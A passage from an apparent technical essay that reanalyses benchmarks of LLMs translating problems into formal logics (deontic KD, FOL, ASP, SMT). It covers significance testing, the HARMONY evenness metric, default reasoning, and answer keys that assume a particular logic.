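| (Bio)ethics (47) | KD by 25 | below 0.0001 | KD by 30 | below 0.00001 |

Chance does not plausibly explain KD's lead over FOL on the ethics problems. The lead would remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, each of which is another opportunity for a fluke. It also doesn't depend on the 13 euthanasia problems, which are variations on one theme and so may not be independent evidence. If we left them out, the p-value would be at most 0.03 with DeepSeek and 0.003 with GPT-4o, even assuming that KD had solved all 13 and FOL none.

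The commonsense reversal has no such support. Even if KD solved no problem that FOL failed, FOL would have had to solve at least six that KD failed for p to fall below 0.05. No two logics in BENR differ by that many problems on commonsense. The biggest gap, 9 to 4 between FOL and DDL_CJ with DeepSeek, has a p-value of at least 0.06.

Ten problems are too few to tell a real reversal from chance. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, does not rank systems within a language because it has only about 26 test items for each. It calculates that if two systems disagree on a quarter of 26 items, a study could reliably detect only a gap of 34 points or more, at a stricter threshold of p = 0.01.

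The two models' results are not independent evidence, because both models were tested on the same ten problems. If some of those problems happen to suit FOL's way of writing sentences, they will probably suit it with either model. Even if we treated the results as independent and added them together, the split would be 5 to 0 at best, with a p-value of 0.06. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* applies the same principle to repeated runs, which make an estimate steadier but do not count as extra problems.

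FOL also leads DDLE and DDL_CJ on commonsense with both models, so it leads in all six comparisons. This is some further evidence in its favour, but the comparisons all use the same two FOL scores, so one lucky run by FOL would improve three of them at once. A p-value of 0.5 doesn't show that the logics are equally good at commonsense. The data are compatible with a real advantage for FOL, no difference, or a modest advantage for KD.

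### A gap that shrinks without reversing

Developers care which logic is better on commonsense. The view that the logic should fit the domain also implies the weaker prediction that KD's advantage will be smaller on commonsense than on ethics, whether or not it disappears. BENR supports this prediction better than the reversal.

We can test it by checking whether KD's share of the problems that only one of the two logics solved is the same in both folders. With DeepSeek, in the pairing least favourable to the prediction, KD alone solves 32 ethical problems and no commonsense problems, while FOL alone solves seven ethical problems and two commonsense problems. If the folder made no difference, the two commonsense problems would be a random draw from the 41 problems that only one logic solved. The chance that both would come from the nine that FOL alone solved is (9 × 8) / (41 × 40), or about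 0.044. With GPT-4o, the corresponding chance is below 0.006 for every possible pairing.

These values make the prediction look somewhat better supported than it is, because we chose ethics and commonsense after seeing the scores, and they are the two folders between which the gap between KD and FOL differs most. The result with DeepSeek might not hold after correcting for that choice. Still, that result and the size of the ethics gap together make it likely that KD's advantage over FOL depends on the kind of problem. They don't show whether the cause is the logic or the single-letter translations.

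So overall scores for KD and FOL can mislead even if KD is never worse. A developer who read them would expect KD to solve about 34 or 38 more problems in every hundred than FOL, but there is no sign of any gain on commonsense problems.

### Changes of ranking on larger tests

Small samples are less of a problem in benchmarks with thousands of questions, so these can show more reliably whether averages hide such differences. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, which combines 54 existing benchmarks and labels each question by subject, required skill and whether it concerns a particular culture. The paper tests 15 open-weight models on 32,954 English questions. In 29.5% of the 105 possible pairs of models, the model that did better on science questions did worse on questions about art and sports.

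BENR compares six pairs of logics with each of two models. In nine of these twelve comparisons, the two logics change order between commonsense and ethics. The commonsense folder is small, so several of these reversals could be due to chance.

The typical model in BenchHub ranked five places higher in its best subject than in its worst. The difference was three places between its best and worst skills, and two between questions with and without a cultural focus. These figures are hard to compare because BenchHub has six broad subjects, three skills and two cultural categories, and more categories give a model more chances of an unusually good or bad rank.

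As on LogiEval, models with similar overall accuracy had different strengths. Among pairs of models whose overall accuracy was within five points, the median overall gap was 1.2 points, but the median of each pair's average gap across subjects was 4.7 points.

BenchHub also changed the mix directly, much as we did with BENR. It drew sets of 1,000 questions, some at random, some balanced by subject and some with the same subjects as the evaluations MixEval and Chatbot Arena. Changing the mix moved a model's English accuracy by an average of 3.4 points. A model's rank differed by a statistically significant amount in 53% of the comparisons between two mixes. That percentage is less informative than the 3.4 points, because BenchHub drew 100 sets for each mix, and with enough draws even a trivial difference becomes significant.

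The top-ranked model sometimes changed as well. On questions selected to suit a legal chatbot, Qwen3-30B-A3B ranked first, but on a balanced set the larger Qwen3-Next-80B did. For a guide to traditional Korean art, the same model led on both sets, and only the lower rankings changed.

### Measuring how well an average represents its parts

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a number called HARMONY for how evenly a system performs across the parts of a benchmark. They first divide the benchmark into k parts, grouping questions to which the model responds in similar ways. Part i has a share w_i of the questions and an accuracy a_i, and μ is the overall accuracy. Each part receives a closeness score,

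K_i = exp(−((a_i − μ) / s)²),

which is 1 when the part's accuracy equals the overall accuracy and falls towards 0 as the two move apart. The width s determines how fast it falls. Multiplying each closeness score by the part's size and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives

p_i = w_i K_i / (w₁K₁ + … + w_kK_k).

HARMONY is the entropy of these numbers, a standard measure of how evenly a total is spread, divided by its maximum:

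H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_k log p_k) / log k.

It is 1 when all the p_i are equal and close to 0 when one part accounts for nearly all of the total. A low value can mean that accuracy varies a lot between parts or that one part makes up most of the benchmark.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated HARMONY for 19 benchmarks with 36 models and found large differences between the benchmarks. They then removed questions that a model treated as near-duplicates, to reduce the influence of overrepresented parts. Accuracy hardly changed on benchmarks with high HARMONY, such as BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), but often changed significantly on those with low HARMONY, such as the medical test PubMedQA. The same pattern appeared when they removed a fixed share of every benchmark, from 10% to 50%. They set no HARMONY threshold below which an average counts as misleading, so their results don't show how many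 benchmarks have misleading averages.

A model with a higher overall score can also perform less evenly. On IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions, Qwen3-8B scored 80.1% and Qwen3-4B scored 76.3%, but the larger model's HARMONY was slightly lower (0.80 compared with 0.82).

Some of the reversals Uzunoğlu and colleagues report have the same weakness as BENR's. On a college physics test, Qwen3-14B beat Qwen3-4B overall, 69.6% to 58.8%, but the smaller model did better on special relativity and electromagnetism. The published percentages imply that these topics had about 14 and 6 questions, so the smaller model led by two questions on the first and one on the second.

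HARMONY does not require the researchers' method of dividing a benchmark, so we can calculate it for BENR's five folders. With DeepSeek, KD gets about 0.81 and FOL about 0.78. A logic that was equally accurate in every folder would get 0.85, because the folders differ in size. FOL's value is surprisingly close to KD's, given that its success rates run from 15% on ethics to 100% on classical logic, while KD's run from 68% to 100%. The values are close because Uzunoğlu and colleagues set the width s in proportion to how far apart the accuracies typically are. FOL's accuracies are far apart, so its s is large and its closeness scores fall more slowly.

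HARMONY also describes one system at a time. Two logics could have the same HARMONY value but opposite strengths, so someone choosing between KD and FOL would still need their scores in each domain.

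## Default reasoning as a test of the two explanations

BENR cannot show whether a logic designed for exceptions does better on default reasoning, because all four of its logics are monotonic. Ishay and Lee mostly study ASP, which is nonmonotonic, but in one experiment they replaced it with SMT and kept the rest of the pipeline the same, including the limit of ten revisions. Neither version included a reference guide to the formalism.

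The two explanations predict different results. If scores depend on how well the logic fits the problem, ASP should do better on defaults but have no particular advantage on puzzles, which both formalisms can express. If they depend on translation skill, the formalism that the models write better should score higher, and teaching them the other one should change the outcome.

### Puzzles, plans and defaults

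Ishay and Lee used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o4-mini, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3. All but DeepSeek V3 reason at length before answering. The models date from 2025, so newer ones would probably make fewer errors with either formalism.

Four of the test sets contain 100 problems each and involve no defaults. ZebraLogic XL consists of logic puzzles like the one about six houses. XXL, a harder set made by the researchers, has grids of up to 12 by 12. SudokuBench has Sudoku puzzles with unusual extra rules. Mystery Blocksworld is a disguised version of a classic planning task, stacking blocks in a given order.

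The default problems come from two collections. Xiu and Liu (2025), in *MultiLogicNMR(er)*, wrote problems in which default rules can conflict. In their introductory example, chest pain normally indicates acid reflux, but John also has shortness of breath, and a second rule then points to a heart attack. If neither rule takes priority, there are two answer sets, one for each diagnosis. There are also two ways to answer a question about them:

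- **Sceptical.** A statement is true if it holds in every answer set, false if its negation does, and otherwise unknown. Whether John has acid reflux is unknown.
- **Credulous.** A statement is true if it holds in at least one answer set, false if its negation does, and unknown if neither appears in any. That John has acid reflux is true. Xiu and Liu discarded problems in which a statement and its negation would both qualify.

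Ishay and Lee sampled 200 problems of each type and another 200 from *BoardgameQA* (Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a collection whose problems state which rule takes priority when two conflict. In one example, a frog has more money than a lion and a dog combined, so by the first rule it builds a power plant near the cat's fields. A second rule, which takes priority, is that anything attacking the fields does not build there. Nothing shows that the frog attacks the fields, so the first rule holds and the frog builds the plant.

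### ASP wins on defaults and SMT on most puzzles

The table gives the average accuracy of the five models in per cent.

| Test set | ASP | SMT | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic XL | 75.2 | 84.0 | SMT by 8.8 |
| ZebraLogic XXL | 56.2 | 72.2 | SMT by 16.0 |
| SudokuBench | 60.8 | 60.0 | ASP by 0.8 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 53.2 | 60.6 | SMT by 7.4 |
| MultiLogicNMR, sceptical | 92.9 | 35.8 | ASP by 57.1 |
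| MultiLogicNMR, credulous | 84.3 | 35.0 | ASP by 49.3 |
| BoardgameQA | 82.1 | 60.1 | ASP by 22.0 |
| Average | 72.1 | 58.2 | ASP by 13.9 |

ASP has the higher overall average, but SMT did better on three of the seven sets. On the four puzzle and planning sets alone, SMT averages 69.2% and ASP 61.4%. ASP's lead on defaults is so large that SMT would have the higher overall average only if puzzles and plans made up at least about 85% of the test.

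This reversal is too large to be luck, unlike the commonsense one in BENR. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, SMT solved all 100 XXL puzzles and ASP solved 85, so SMT alone solved 15 and ASP alone solved none. The p-value for that split is about 0.00006. (Another of the paper's tables gives ASP 88 instead of 85, which would raise the p-value to 0.0005.) On the sceptical questions, the same model got all 200 right with ASP and 64 with SMT.

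### One default in both formalisms

One of Xiu and Liu's problems concerns someone called Sinclair. It states, among other things, that Sinclair is pure and that anyone who is pure is financial, unless he is actual. The adjectives make little sense together, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. One question is whether Sinclair is *not* financial, and the correct answer is "false".

In ASP, the fact and the rule take one line each:

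```
pure(sinclair).
financial(X) :- pure(X), not actual(X).
```

The program has no way to derive that Sinclair is actual, so it derives that he is financial.

The obvious SMT version uses the same words with ordinary negation:

pure

(pure ∧ ¬actual) → financial

These formulas leave open whether Sinclair is actual. With "pure" fixed as true, there are four possibilities:

| Actual | Financial | Consistent with the formulas? |
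|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes |
| no | no | no |

To test whether Sinclair is financial, we add the assumption that he is not. The second row remains, so "financial" does not follow. If we instead assume that he *is* financial, the first and third rows remain, so "not financial" does not follow either. The solver has worked correctly, but the system has to answer "unknown".

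The SMT systems' errors fit this pattern. Ishay and Lee report that the systems answered "unknown" to 94.5% of the sceptical questions and 72.5% of the BoardgameQA questions, although "unknown" was the correct answer to about a third. A system that always answered "unknown" would score about 33%, close to the 35.8% that SMT achieved on the sceptical questions.

If the 72.5% is an average over all five models, at least 39% of the answers on BoardgameQA were wrongly "unknown", which limits accuracy to about 61%. Actual accuracy was 60.1%, so the SMT systems would have been right nearly every time they answered "yes" or "no".

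BoardgameQA probably suits SMT better because only some of its conflicts require showing that something cannot be proved. Kazemi and colleagues distinguish two cases. If the rule that supports the conclusion has priority, one only has to prove that rule's condition, which SMT can do. If the opposing rule has priority, as in the frog example, one must also show that its condition cannot be proved. The direct SMT translation fails in this second case for the same reason as with Sinclair.

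### Closing the rules by hand

Ishay and Lee describe the problem as a fundamental mismatch, because SMT has no direct way to express "assume this is false unless you can prove it". But an indirect way has long been available. It is called completion, and Dhakal and Lierler (2026) use it in *EZSMT Version 3, Matured*, a system that turns ASP programs into SMT formulas. For each statement, we collect every fact and rule that could establish it, and add that it is true *only if* one of them applies. For Sinclair this gives:

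- pure ↔ true, because it is a fact.
- actual ↔ false, because no fact or rule leads to it.
- financial ↔ (pure ∧ ¬actual), because only one rule leads to it.

Only the third row of the table is left, so an SMT solver can prove that Sinclair is financial. If we learn that he is actual, the second line changes to "actual ↔ true" and the conclusion no longer follows. The solver is still monotonic, but we *replaced* a formula instead of adding one.

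In the completed formulas, "financial" is false whenever nothing establishes it. To distinguish "false" from "unknown", the translation needs another symbol for "not financial", closed in the same way. Once Sinclair is actual, neither symbol is true, so the answer is "unknown", which is correct.

Completion also works when defaults conflict. Each answer set becomes one solution of the formulas. A statement holds sceptically if adding its negation leaves no solution, and credulously if adding the statement itself leaves at least one.

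The method needs a correction when rules are circular. Suppose the only rule about *a* is "*a* if *a*". Completion gives a ↔ a, which allows *a* to be true, but ASP does not let a statement support itself. Dhakal and Lierler therefore number the statements and require each one to have a higher number than those it is derived from. No number is higher than itself, so *a* cannot be derived from *a*. Without circular rules, completion alone is exact. *System ASPMT2SMT* (Bartholomew and Lee, 2025) relies on that result to compile programs for Z3. Lee is also one of the two researchers who compared ASP with SMT.

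Circumscription, another classical method, keeps the formulas unchanged but restricts which solutions count. *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning* (2019) explains that it considers only those with as few exceptions as possible. If we treat being actual as the exception, we discard the first two rows of Sinclair's table and reach the same conclusion.

SMT can express these default problems, but a model cannot translate them one sentence at a time. To close the rules, the model has to find everything that bears on each statement, including statements that no rule supports, and rewrite a formula whenever a new rule appears. In ASP, each "unless" sentence becomes one rule, and the solver closes the rules automatically. The two explanations don't really compete here, because ASP's logic gives it an advantage by making the translation easier.

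One result suggests that models can sometimes do this work without being told to. SMT scored 80.0% on BoardgameQA with o4-mini and between 49.5% and 64.0% with the other four models. Perhaps o4-mini closed the rules correctly or worked out the exceptions itself before writing the formulas, but the scores don't show which.

### A short guide removes most of SMT's lead on puzzles

Ishay and Lee think SMT did better on puzzles mainly because models had seen more of it in training, since many programmers use Z3 through Python. They did not measure this, but they did test whether instruction in ASP would help, by adding one of two guides to the prompt. The longer guide summarized the manual for the ASP solver clingo in about 22,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The compact guide covered only the most common constructions, in 2,600 tokens.

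| Test set | ASP, no guide | ASP, long guide | ASP, compact guide | SMT, no guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic XL | 75.2 | 88.6 | 88.5 | 84.0 |
| ZebraLogic XXL | 56.2 | 61.6 | 71.3 | 72.2 |
| SudokuBench | 60.8 | 61.0 | 59.8 | 60.0 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 53.2 | 68.8 | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Average | 61.4 | 70.0 | 73.1 | 69.2 |

With the compact guide, ASP overtakes SMT on average. The logic and the puzzles didn't change, so ASP's earlier deficit must have come largely from how the models wrote ASP code. But SMT received no guide, and one might have raised its scores too, so we can't conclude that ASP is the better choice for puzzles.

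On XXL, the four reasoning models left out a constraint in 66 programs with the long guide, compared with 46 without a guide and 32 with the compact one. Ishay and Lee suggest that the long guide's extra text distracted the models from the puzzle.

Much of SMT's lead also came from a single model. On ZebraLogic XL, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 97% with SMT and 38% with ASP. Without Flash, ASP would have led by 84.5% to 80.8%. Of Flash's 62 failures with ASP, 61 were programs with no answer set. The notation for distance is a likely cause. In clingo, the distance between two houses is `|H1-H2|`, but a model used to Python may write `abs(H1-H2)`. Clingo treats that as a name instead of calculating it, and a name never equals a number, so a clue that puts two people three houses apart rules out every arrangement. Flash's ASP score rose to 84.3% with the compact guide, which lists the correct notation.

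The gain on Mystery Blocksworld is harder to interpret. Ishay and Lee say their prompts were not engineered for particular tasks, but the compact guide contains a complete ASP program for the ordinary Blocksworld. Mystery Blocksworld is a disguised version of that task, so a model that recognized it would already have had most of the solution. Without this set, the average gain from the guide falls from about 12 points to 9.

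The guide made little difference on the default problems. ASP's score went from 92.9% to 90.5% on sceptical questions, from 84.3% to 81.0% on credulous ones and from 82.1% to 82.4% on BoardgameQA. The models apparently already knew how to write a default in ASP. A guide to SMT that explained completion would be a more informative test. If it brought SMT's scores close to ASP's on these problems, lack of instruction would explain most of the gap.

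### Revisions matter less for defaults

Ishay and Lee call self-correction the main reason for their system's performance. With the compact guide, the average over all seven sets rose from 54.6% for first drafts to 78.0% after revision. Most of this gain came from fixing syntax errors. In the reasoning models' programs for ZebraLogic and SudokuBench, the number of final programs that failed to compile fell from 360 to 18.

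Revision raised the average on XXL from 38.0% to 71.3%, but it raised the average on credulous questions only from 80.3% to 81.0%. Even without a guide, the models' first ASP drafts answered 88.6% of the sceptical questions and 87.4% of the credulous ones correctly. ASP's lead on MultiLogicNMR therefore does not depend on the revision loop. We can't tell how much the loop helped SMT, because the only published SMT scores without revisions come from a different method.

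The models differed widely in how well they judged their own programs. Of the solutions Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted, 5% were wrong, compared with 37% for DeepSeek V3.

### When the better-fitting logic loses

DeepSeek V3 is the clearest exception to ASP's success on defaults. On BoardgameQA it scored 41.5% with ASP and 64.0% with SMT, a difference of 45 problems out of 200. With ASP it made an average of 6.5 revisions per problem, which raised its score by less than five points. The model could not write ASP reliably, so the logic's suitability for defaults helped it little. Its SMT score may also have benefited from the large share of questions whose correct answer is "unknown", since a system can get those right without proving anything.

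On BoardgameQA, the models did best on average without a solver, scoring 84.7%, against 82.1% with ASP and 60.1% with SMT. Ishay and Lee suggest that the stated priorities make the conflicts easy to resolve by a fixed procedure, and that the models may have seen the problems in training. For the four reasoning models, however, ASP with the compact guide raised the score slightly, from 88.0% to 92.0%. On MultiLogicNMR, where a model may have to keep track of several answer sets, the averages without a solver were only 59.0% for sceptical questions and 52.9% for credulous ones.

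The models did worse with SMT than unaided on all three default-reasoning sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 89.8% of the BoardgameQA questions correctly in prose but 52.0% with SMT. It evidently handled most of the exceptions correctly in prose but failed to encode them when it wrote the formulas.

Adding ASP also changed which models did best. Unaided, o4-mini averaged 63.4% over the seven sets and Gemini 2.5 Flash 43.3%. With ASP and the compact guide, Flash led by 86.9% to 82.3%. Ishay and Lee tentatively suggest that Flash writes code better while o4-mini is better at reasoning directly. But with ASP and no guide, o4-mini still led by 78.1% to 69.4%, so which model did better depended on the guide as well as on ASP.

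### The same defaults in freer English

MultiLogicNMR is unusually easy to translate into ASP. Xiu and Liu generated its English from ASP rules with fixed templates, so every default has the form "if …, then …, unless …", and a model only has to reverse the template. They also had GPT-4o-mini reword the problems. For example, Sinclair "is pure" in the original but "exhibits an essence of purity" in the reworded version, where the rule refers to someone who "embodies purity". If a model gives these two phrases different names in ASP, the rule never applies.

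Xiu and Liu tested o3-mini with a simpler system that translated each problem into ASP once, without revisions. Its accuracy on sceptical questions was 71.3% with the template sentences and 36.0% with the reworded ones. When o3-mini answered directly after seeing a few examples, it scored 51.9% and 55.5%, respectively. Using ASP was therefore much more accurate than answering directly on the template sentences but much less accurate on the reworded ones, although the rewording was supposed to leave the logic unchanged.

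The rewording changed the logic of at least one problem. In the original Sinclair problem, one rule concludes that he is not sorry, unless he is not relieved. Another concludes that he is not relieved, unless he is not sorry. Both rules also have other exceptions. Each rule can block the other, which produces two answer sets, so whether he is not sorry is unknown. In the reworded version that Xiu and Liu print, the second rule concludes that he *does* feel relieved. Nothing now blocks the first rule, so it follows that he does not express regret. The listed answer is still "unknown", so a system that translated the new sentences correctly would be marked wrong.

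## Whether the answer key already assumes a logic

The faulty label on the reworded Sinclair problem is a mistake that anyone can correct. But an answer key, the set of labels researchers use to mark a system's answers, can favour one formalism even when nobody has made a mistake. This happens when logics disagree about what follows from the same premises and the labels come from one of them.

### Ross's inference

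In 1941 the philosopher Alf Ross drew attention to inferences such as "you must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie." This is valid in KD because if you tell the truth in every acceptable world, then you tell the truth or lie in every acceptable world. The same argument works for the best worlds in DDLE. Ordinary speakers reject the inference because the conclusion sounds as if lying would be good enough.

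With permission, the mismatch is reversed, because people readily draw an inference that is not valid in KD. From "you may have cake or fruit", they conclude "you may have cake", which philosophers call a free choice inference. In KD, P(A ∨ B) requires only one acceptable world where you have cake or fruit, and in that world you might have only fruit.

Adding free choice to KD as an axiom would make permission to do one thing imply permission to do anything. KD already allows the step from P A to P(A ∨ B) for any B, for the same reason that it allows Ross's inference, and free choice would then give P B. For example, permission to have cake would imply permission to rob a bank. So a logic that follows ordinary speech on free choice has to give up something that KD validates.

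The choice of label therefore affects which formalism looks better. KD gets Ross's inference right only if the key labels it valid. If the key labels it invalid, FOL with a name for each act gets it right, but only because nothing follows from Must(s) until someone adds an axiom.

### Two labels for every problem

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) gave each of their 200 problems two labels. The everyday label records whether people generally accept the inference, and the formal label records whether it is valid in classical logic or its standard modal extensions. The problems cover ten patterns, with 20 for each. The researchers started from a few examples per pattern, had a language model generate more, and picked the best with the help of annotators trained in logic.

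The two labels are the same for four patterns. For example, "It is raining, and if it rains the ground is wet, so the ground is wet" is accepted under both labels, and "It is raining, so it is raining and cold" is rejected under both. The labels differ for the other six patterns, which make up 120 of the 200 problems.

Suppose a system translates every problem perfectly into standard modal logic and answers "no" whenever there is no proof. With the same formulas, it would match all 200 formal labels (100%) but only 80 of the everyday ones (40%). Ozeki and colleagues chose their patterns to bring out disagreements, so the difference would be smaller on most tests.

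Seven open-weight language models answered directly, without a solver. Four were reasoning models, which their developers trained to reason at length before answering. The other three were prompted to reason step by step. The table shows how often each group matched the everyday label on the six disputed patterns.

| Inference | Everyday / formal label | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
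| 2 + 2 is not 5, so if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside | no / yes | 1.3% | 40.0% |
| You must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie | no / yes | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake | yes / no | 36.3% | 80.0% |
| It might be raining or snowing, so it might be raining | yes / no | 58.8% | 96.7% |
| You may take the train, so you may also not take it | yes / no | 16.3% | 38.3% |
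| It might be raining, so it might not be raining | yes / no | 2.5% | 41.7% |

On the four undisputed patterns, the reasoning models were right every time.

The first row illustrates vacuous truth. In classical logic, "if A, then B" means only "not A, or B", so it is true whenever A is false. One reasoning model, given a similar problem about the Eiffel Tower and Socrates, rewrote the conditional this way and answered "yes". A related model without the extra training rejected an instance of Ross's inference about recycling a bottle or incinerating it at home. It argued partly that burning plastic is bad for health and the environment. That is a reason not to burn the bottle, but it doesn't explain why the inference fails, so a model that gives the everyday answer may not understand "or" in the everyday way.

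Ozeki and colleagues summarize such results with a measure called formalist bias. It is the share of answers to the disputed problems that match the formal label minus the share that match the everyday label. It runs from −1 (always everyday) to 1 (always formal), and "undetermined" answers count toward neither share. They also added one of two instructions to the prompt, asking the model for an everyday interpretation or for strict formal logic.

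| Model | No instruction | Everyday | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 0.62 | −0.04 | 0.99 |
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 0.75 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think (reasoning) | 0.36 | −0.50 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3 Thinking (reasoning) | 0.45 | −0.52 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.41 | −0.51 | −0.13 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct | −0.12 | −0.37 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 Instruct | −0.27 | −0.65 | 0.95 |

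The two Olmo models share a base model, as do the two Qwen models, and the reasoning version in each pair is more formalist. Ozeki and colleagues infer that training on mathematics and science pushes models towards textbook logic. The comparison fits this explanation but doesn't test it directly.

They describe the effect of instructions as limited and uneven. Six of the seven models followed formal logic almost completely when told to, but none came close to −1 when told to answer in an everyday way. The two gpt-oss models still gave the formal answer nearly half the time. Telling the models to first work out which style of reasoning was appropriate had no consistent effect.

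Still, the shifts are large. One instruction raised Qwen3 Thinking's share of everyday answers from 28% to 76%. Without an instruction, the prompt asks only whether one statement "follows from" another, which can be read in a formal or an everyday sense. The scores in the first table therefore partly reflect how each model interpreted the question. The gpt-oss models' formal answers even after the everyday instruction are better evidence of a real bias.

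The everyday labels come from the literature in logic, philosophy and linguistics, and Ozeki and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked them against the judgments of large numbers of people. The last two rows of the first table look especially doubtful as strict inferences. Someone who says that it might be raining suggests that they aren't sure, but they can add "in fact, I can hear it" without contradicting themselves. Linguists call such a suggestion an implicature, and because the speaker can cancel it, it behaves more like a default than a deduction.

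Treating the permission version as a strict rule would also conflict with KD. In KD, if you must take the train, then you may take it. The rule would add that you are also allowed not to take it, so you wouldn't have to take it, and by the same reasoning nothing could be obligatory.

### A key that follows two conventions

An earlier benchmark from the same group, presented in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025), has one label per problem, but the labels follow two conventions. Its 640 problems about obligation and permission cover eleven patterns. For eight patterns, the answer key follows standard deontic logic (KD). For the other three, it follows ordinary intuition, accepting free choice and rejecting both Ross's inference and the corresponding step from "you may learn to sing" to "you may learn to sing or dance".

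Those three patterns account for 160 of the 640 problems, so a flawless KD system would score 75%. GPT-4o scored 84.2% by answering directly, and three of the four other models also beat 75%. Someone who used this benchmark to compare a KD prover with a plain language model would conclude that the prover lowered accuracy, even if it never made a mistake.

Models can pick up the key's conventions from very few examples. On the 40 problems based on Ross's inference, GPT-4o initially matched the key 40% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 10%. When the prompt included one labelled example of each pattern, both scored 100%. The example for Ross's inference was about mailing a letter or burning it, and its label said that the conclusion does not follow. Ozeki and colleagues suspect that such gains come from superficial matching of sentence patterns. Whatever the cause, the low initial scores did not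 show that the models were unable to give the everyday answer.

English wording can also undermine one of the patterns for which the key follows KD. GPT-4o accepted only 57% of inferences from "must" to "may", but all the logically equivalent inferences from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". Ozeki and colleagues treat this as an inconsistency, but some of their problems express permission as "you can choose to". GPT-4o rejected the inference from "You must take care of your health" to "You can choose to take care of your health", on the grounds that a choice implies an option. Most people would probably reject it too. The advantage KD gets from building in this step therefore depends on how a test's makers phrase permission.

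### Contracts relabelled for a solver

Researchers sometimes change a key deliberately so that a solver can meet it. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, did so with ContractNLI, a collection of questions about real non-disclosure agreements. Its original labels reflect how a reader would interpret the contract. The researchers replaced them with labels based on satisfiability, the property that an SMT solver checks. For a premise P and a hypothesis H:

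- H is entailed if P ∧ ¬H is unsatisfiable.
- H is contradicted if P ∧ H is unsatisfiable.
- H is neutral in all other cases.

This changed 109 labels, 71 of them from "entailed" to "neutral". The paper gives the number of relabelled examples as 400 in one place and 500 in another, so the changes affect either 27% or 22% of them. A system that matched every new label would score either 73% or 78% against the old ones.

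In one of the changed examples, the contract lets the recipient use confidential information solely for the purpose the other party disclosed it for. The hypothesis is that the recipient may not use the information for purposes other than those stated in the agreement. Under the new key this doesn't follow, because the agreement might not state the purpose of the disclosure. A lawyer could reasonably care about that gap. Another change is harder to defend. A clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed", and the hypothesis is that confidential information may include information conveyed verbally. The new label is "neutral", on the grounds that the premise doesn't state that speaking is a way of disclosing information.

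Even a definition based on satisfiability requires judgment, because someone has to decide which assumptions belong in P. Two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were over whether a hypothesis was entailed or neutral. A logician settled those cases.

An answer key that favored the solver did not guarantee it a good score, because failures in translating problems into Z3 code can outweigh that advantage. Compared with answering directly, using Z3 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 63.1% to 74.5% but lowered the other four models' accuracy by 6 to 23 points. Faulty code was part of the problem, as more than a fifth of DeepSeek's and Llama's programs were still unusable after three rounds of repair.

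The labels still affect what counts as a mistake. When the models answered directly, their most common error was to call a neutral hypothesis entailed. Some of those answers would have been correct under the original labels. Wang and colleagues did not publish scores under both sets of labels, so we can't tell how much of Claude's gain with Z3 came from the relabelling.

### "Birds fly" as a default and as a deduction

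In default reasoning, changing a single word in the question can change the correct answer. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested 28 models on 20 patterns of default reasoning whose premises are generics, which are generalizations that allow exceptions, such as "Birds fly". The answer key follows expert judgments reported in the literature. The best of the models, which all date from 2024 or earlier, already scored about 96% on the patterns the researchers considered uncontroversial.

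For eight simple patterns, Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked about the same inference in two ways. For example, given that birds fly and Tweety is a bird, they asked whether we can *defeasibly infer* that Tweety flies (yes) and whether it *deductively follows* (no). Average accuracy across the models ranged from 59% to 87% on the defeasible questions, and from 25% to 61% on the deductive questions for seven of the patterns. In the eighth, a premise contradicts the conclusion, so the answer to both questions is "no", and the models averaged 90% on the deductive version.

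On the Tweety pattern, the averages were 80.5% and 25.1%. Models that did better on one question tended to do worse on the other, with a correlation of −0.68, so two researchers who each used only one of the questions could rank the same models in roughly opposite orders. The correlation may have little to do with logic, since a model that always answers "yes" would score 100% on the first question and 0% on the second.

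A third version replaced "birds" with "all birds", which makes the correct answer to the deductive question "yes". Accuracy was 65–75% on four patterns but 7–38% on the other four. In the low-scoring patterns, another premise conflicts with the claim about all birds. For example, the premises might be that all birds fly, Tweety is a bird and Tweety does not fly. In classical logic it follows that Tweety flies, but the models nearly always said it doesn't. Kirkpatrick and Sterken conclude that models fail to distinguish generics from universal statements. At least for these four patterns, the low scores could equally reflect a sensible reluctance to draw conclusions from premises that can't all be true.

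Asking the models to reason step by step lowered accuracy by an average of 11 points among those that had scored above 75%. In a sample of the errors, the researchers found models treating "birds fly" as "all birds fly" or insisting on strict deduction. Ozeki and colleagues later found the same tendency in reasoning models, although both versions of GPT-4o improved when they reasoned step by step.

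### Default logics disagree about a doctor

Even if the answer key used a nonmonotonic logic, some labels would still be unsettled, because these logics disagree with one another. *Defeasible Systems in Legal Reasoning*, by Calegari, Contissa and colleagues, applies several of them to an invented malpractice case in which a patient claims that his doctor harmed him. A doctor who harms a patient is liable unless proven not negligent, and following medical guidelines counts as being careful. One expert testifies that the doctor harmed the patient, and another testifies that she followed the guidelines. The researchers wrote this as two main rules, one leading from harm to liability and the other from following the guidelines to no liability.

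With no priority between the rules, the systems gave different results:

- **Defeasible Logic**, a rule-based system in which conflicting conclusions can defeat each other, derived neither that Mary is liable nor that she is not.
- **ASP** found the program contradictory and produced no answer set.
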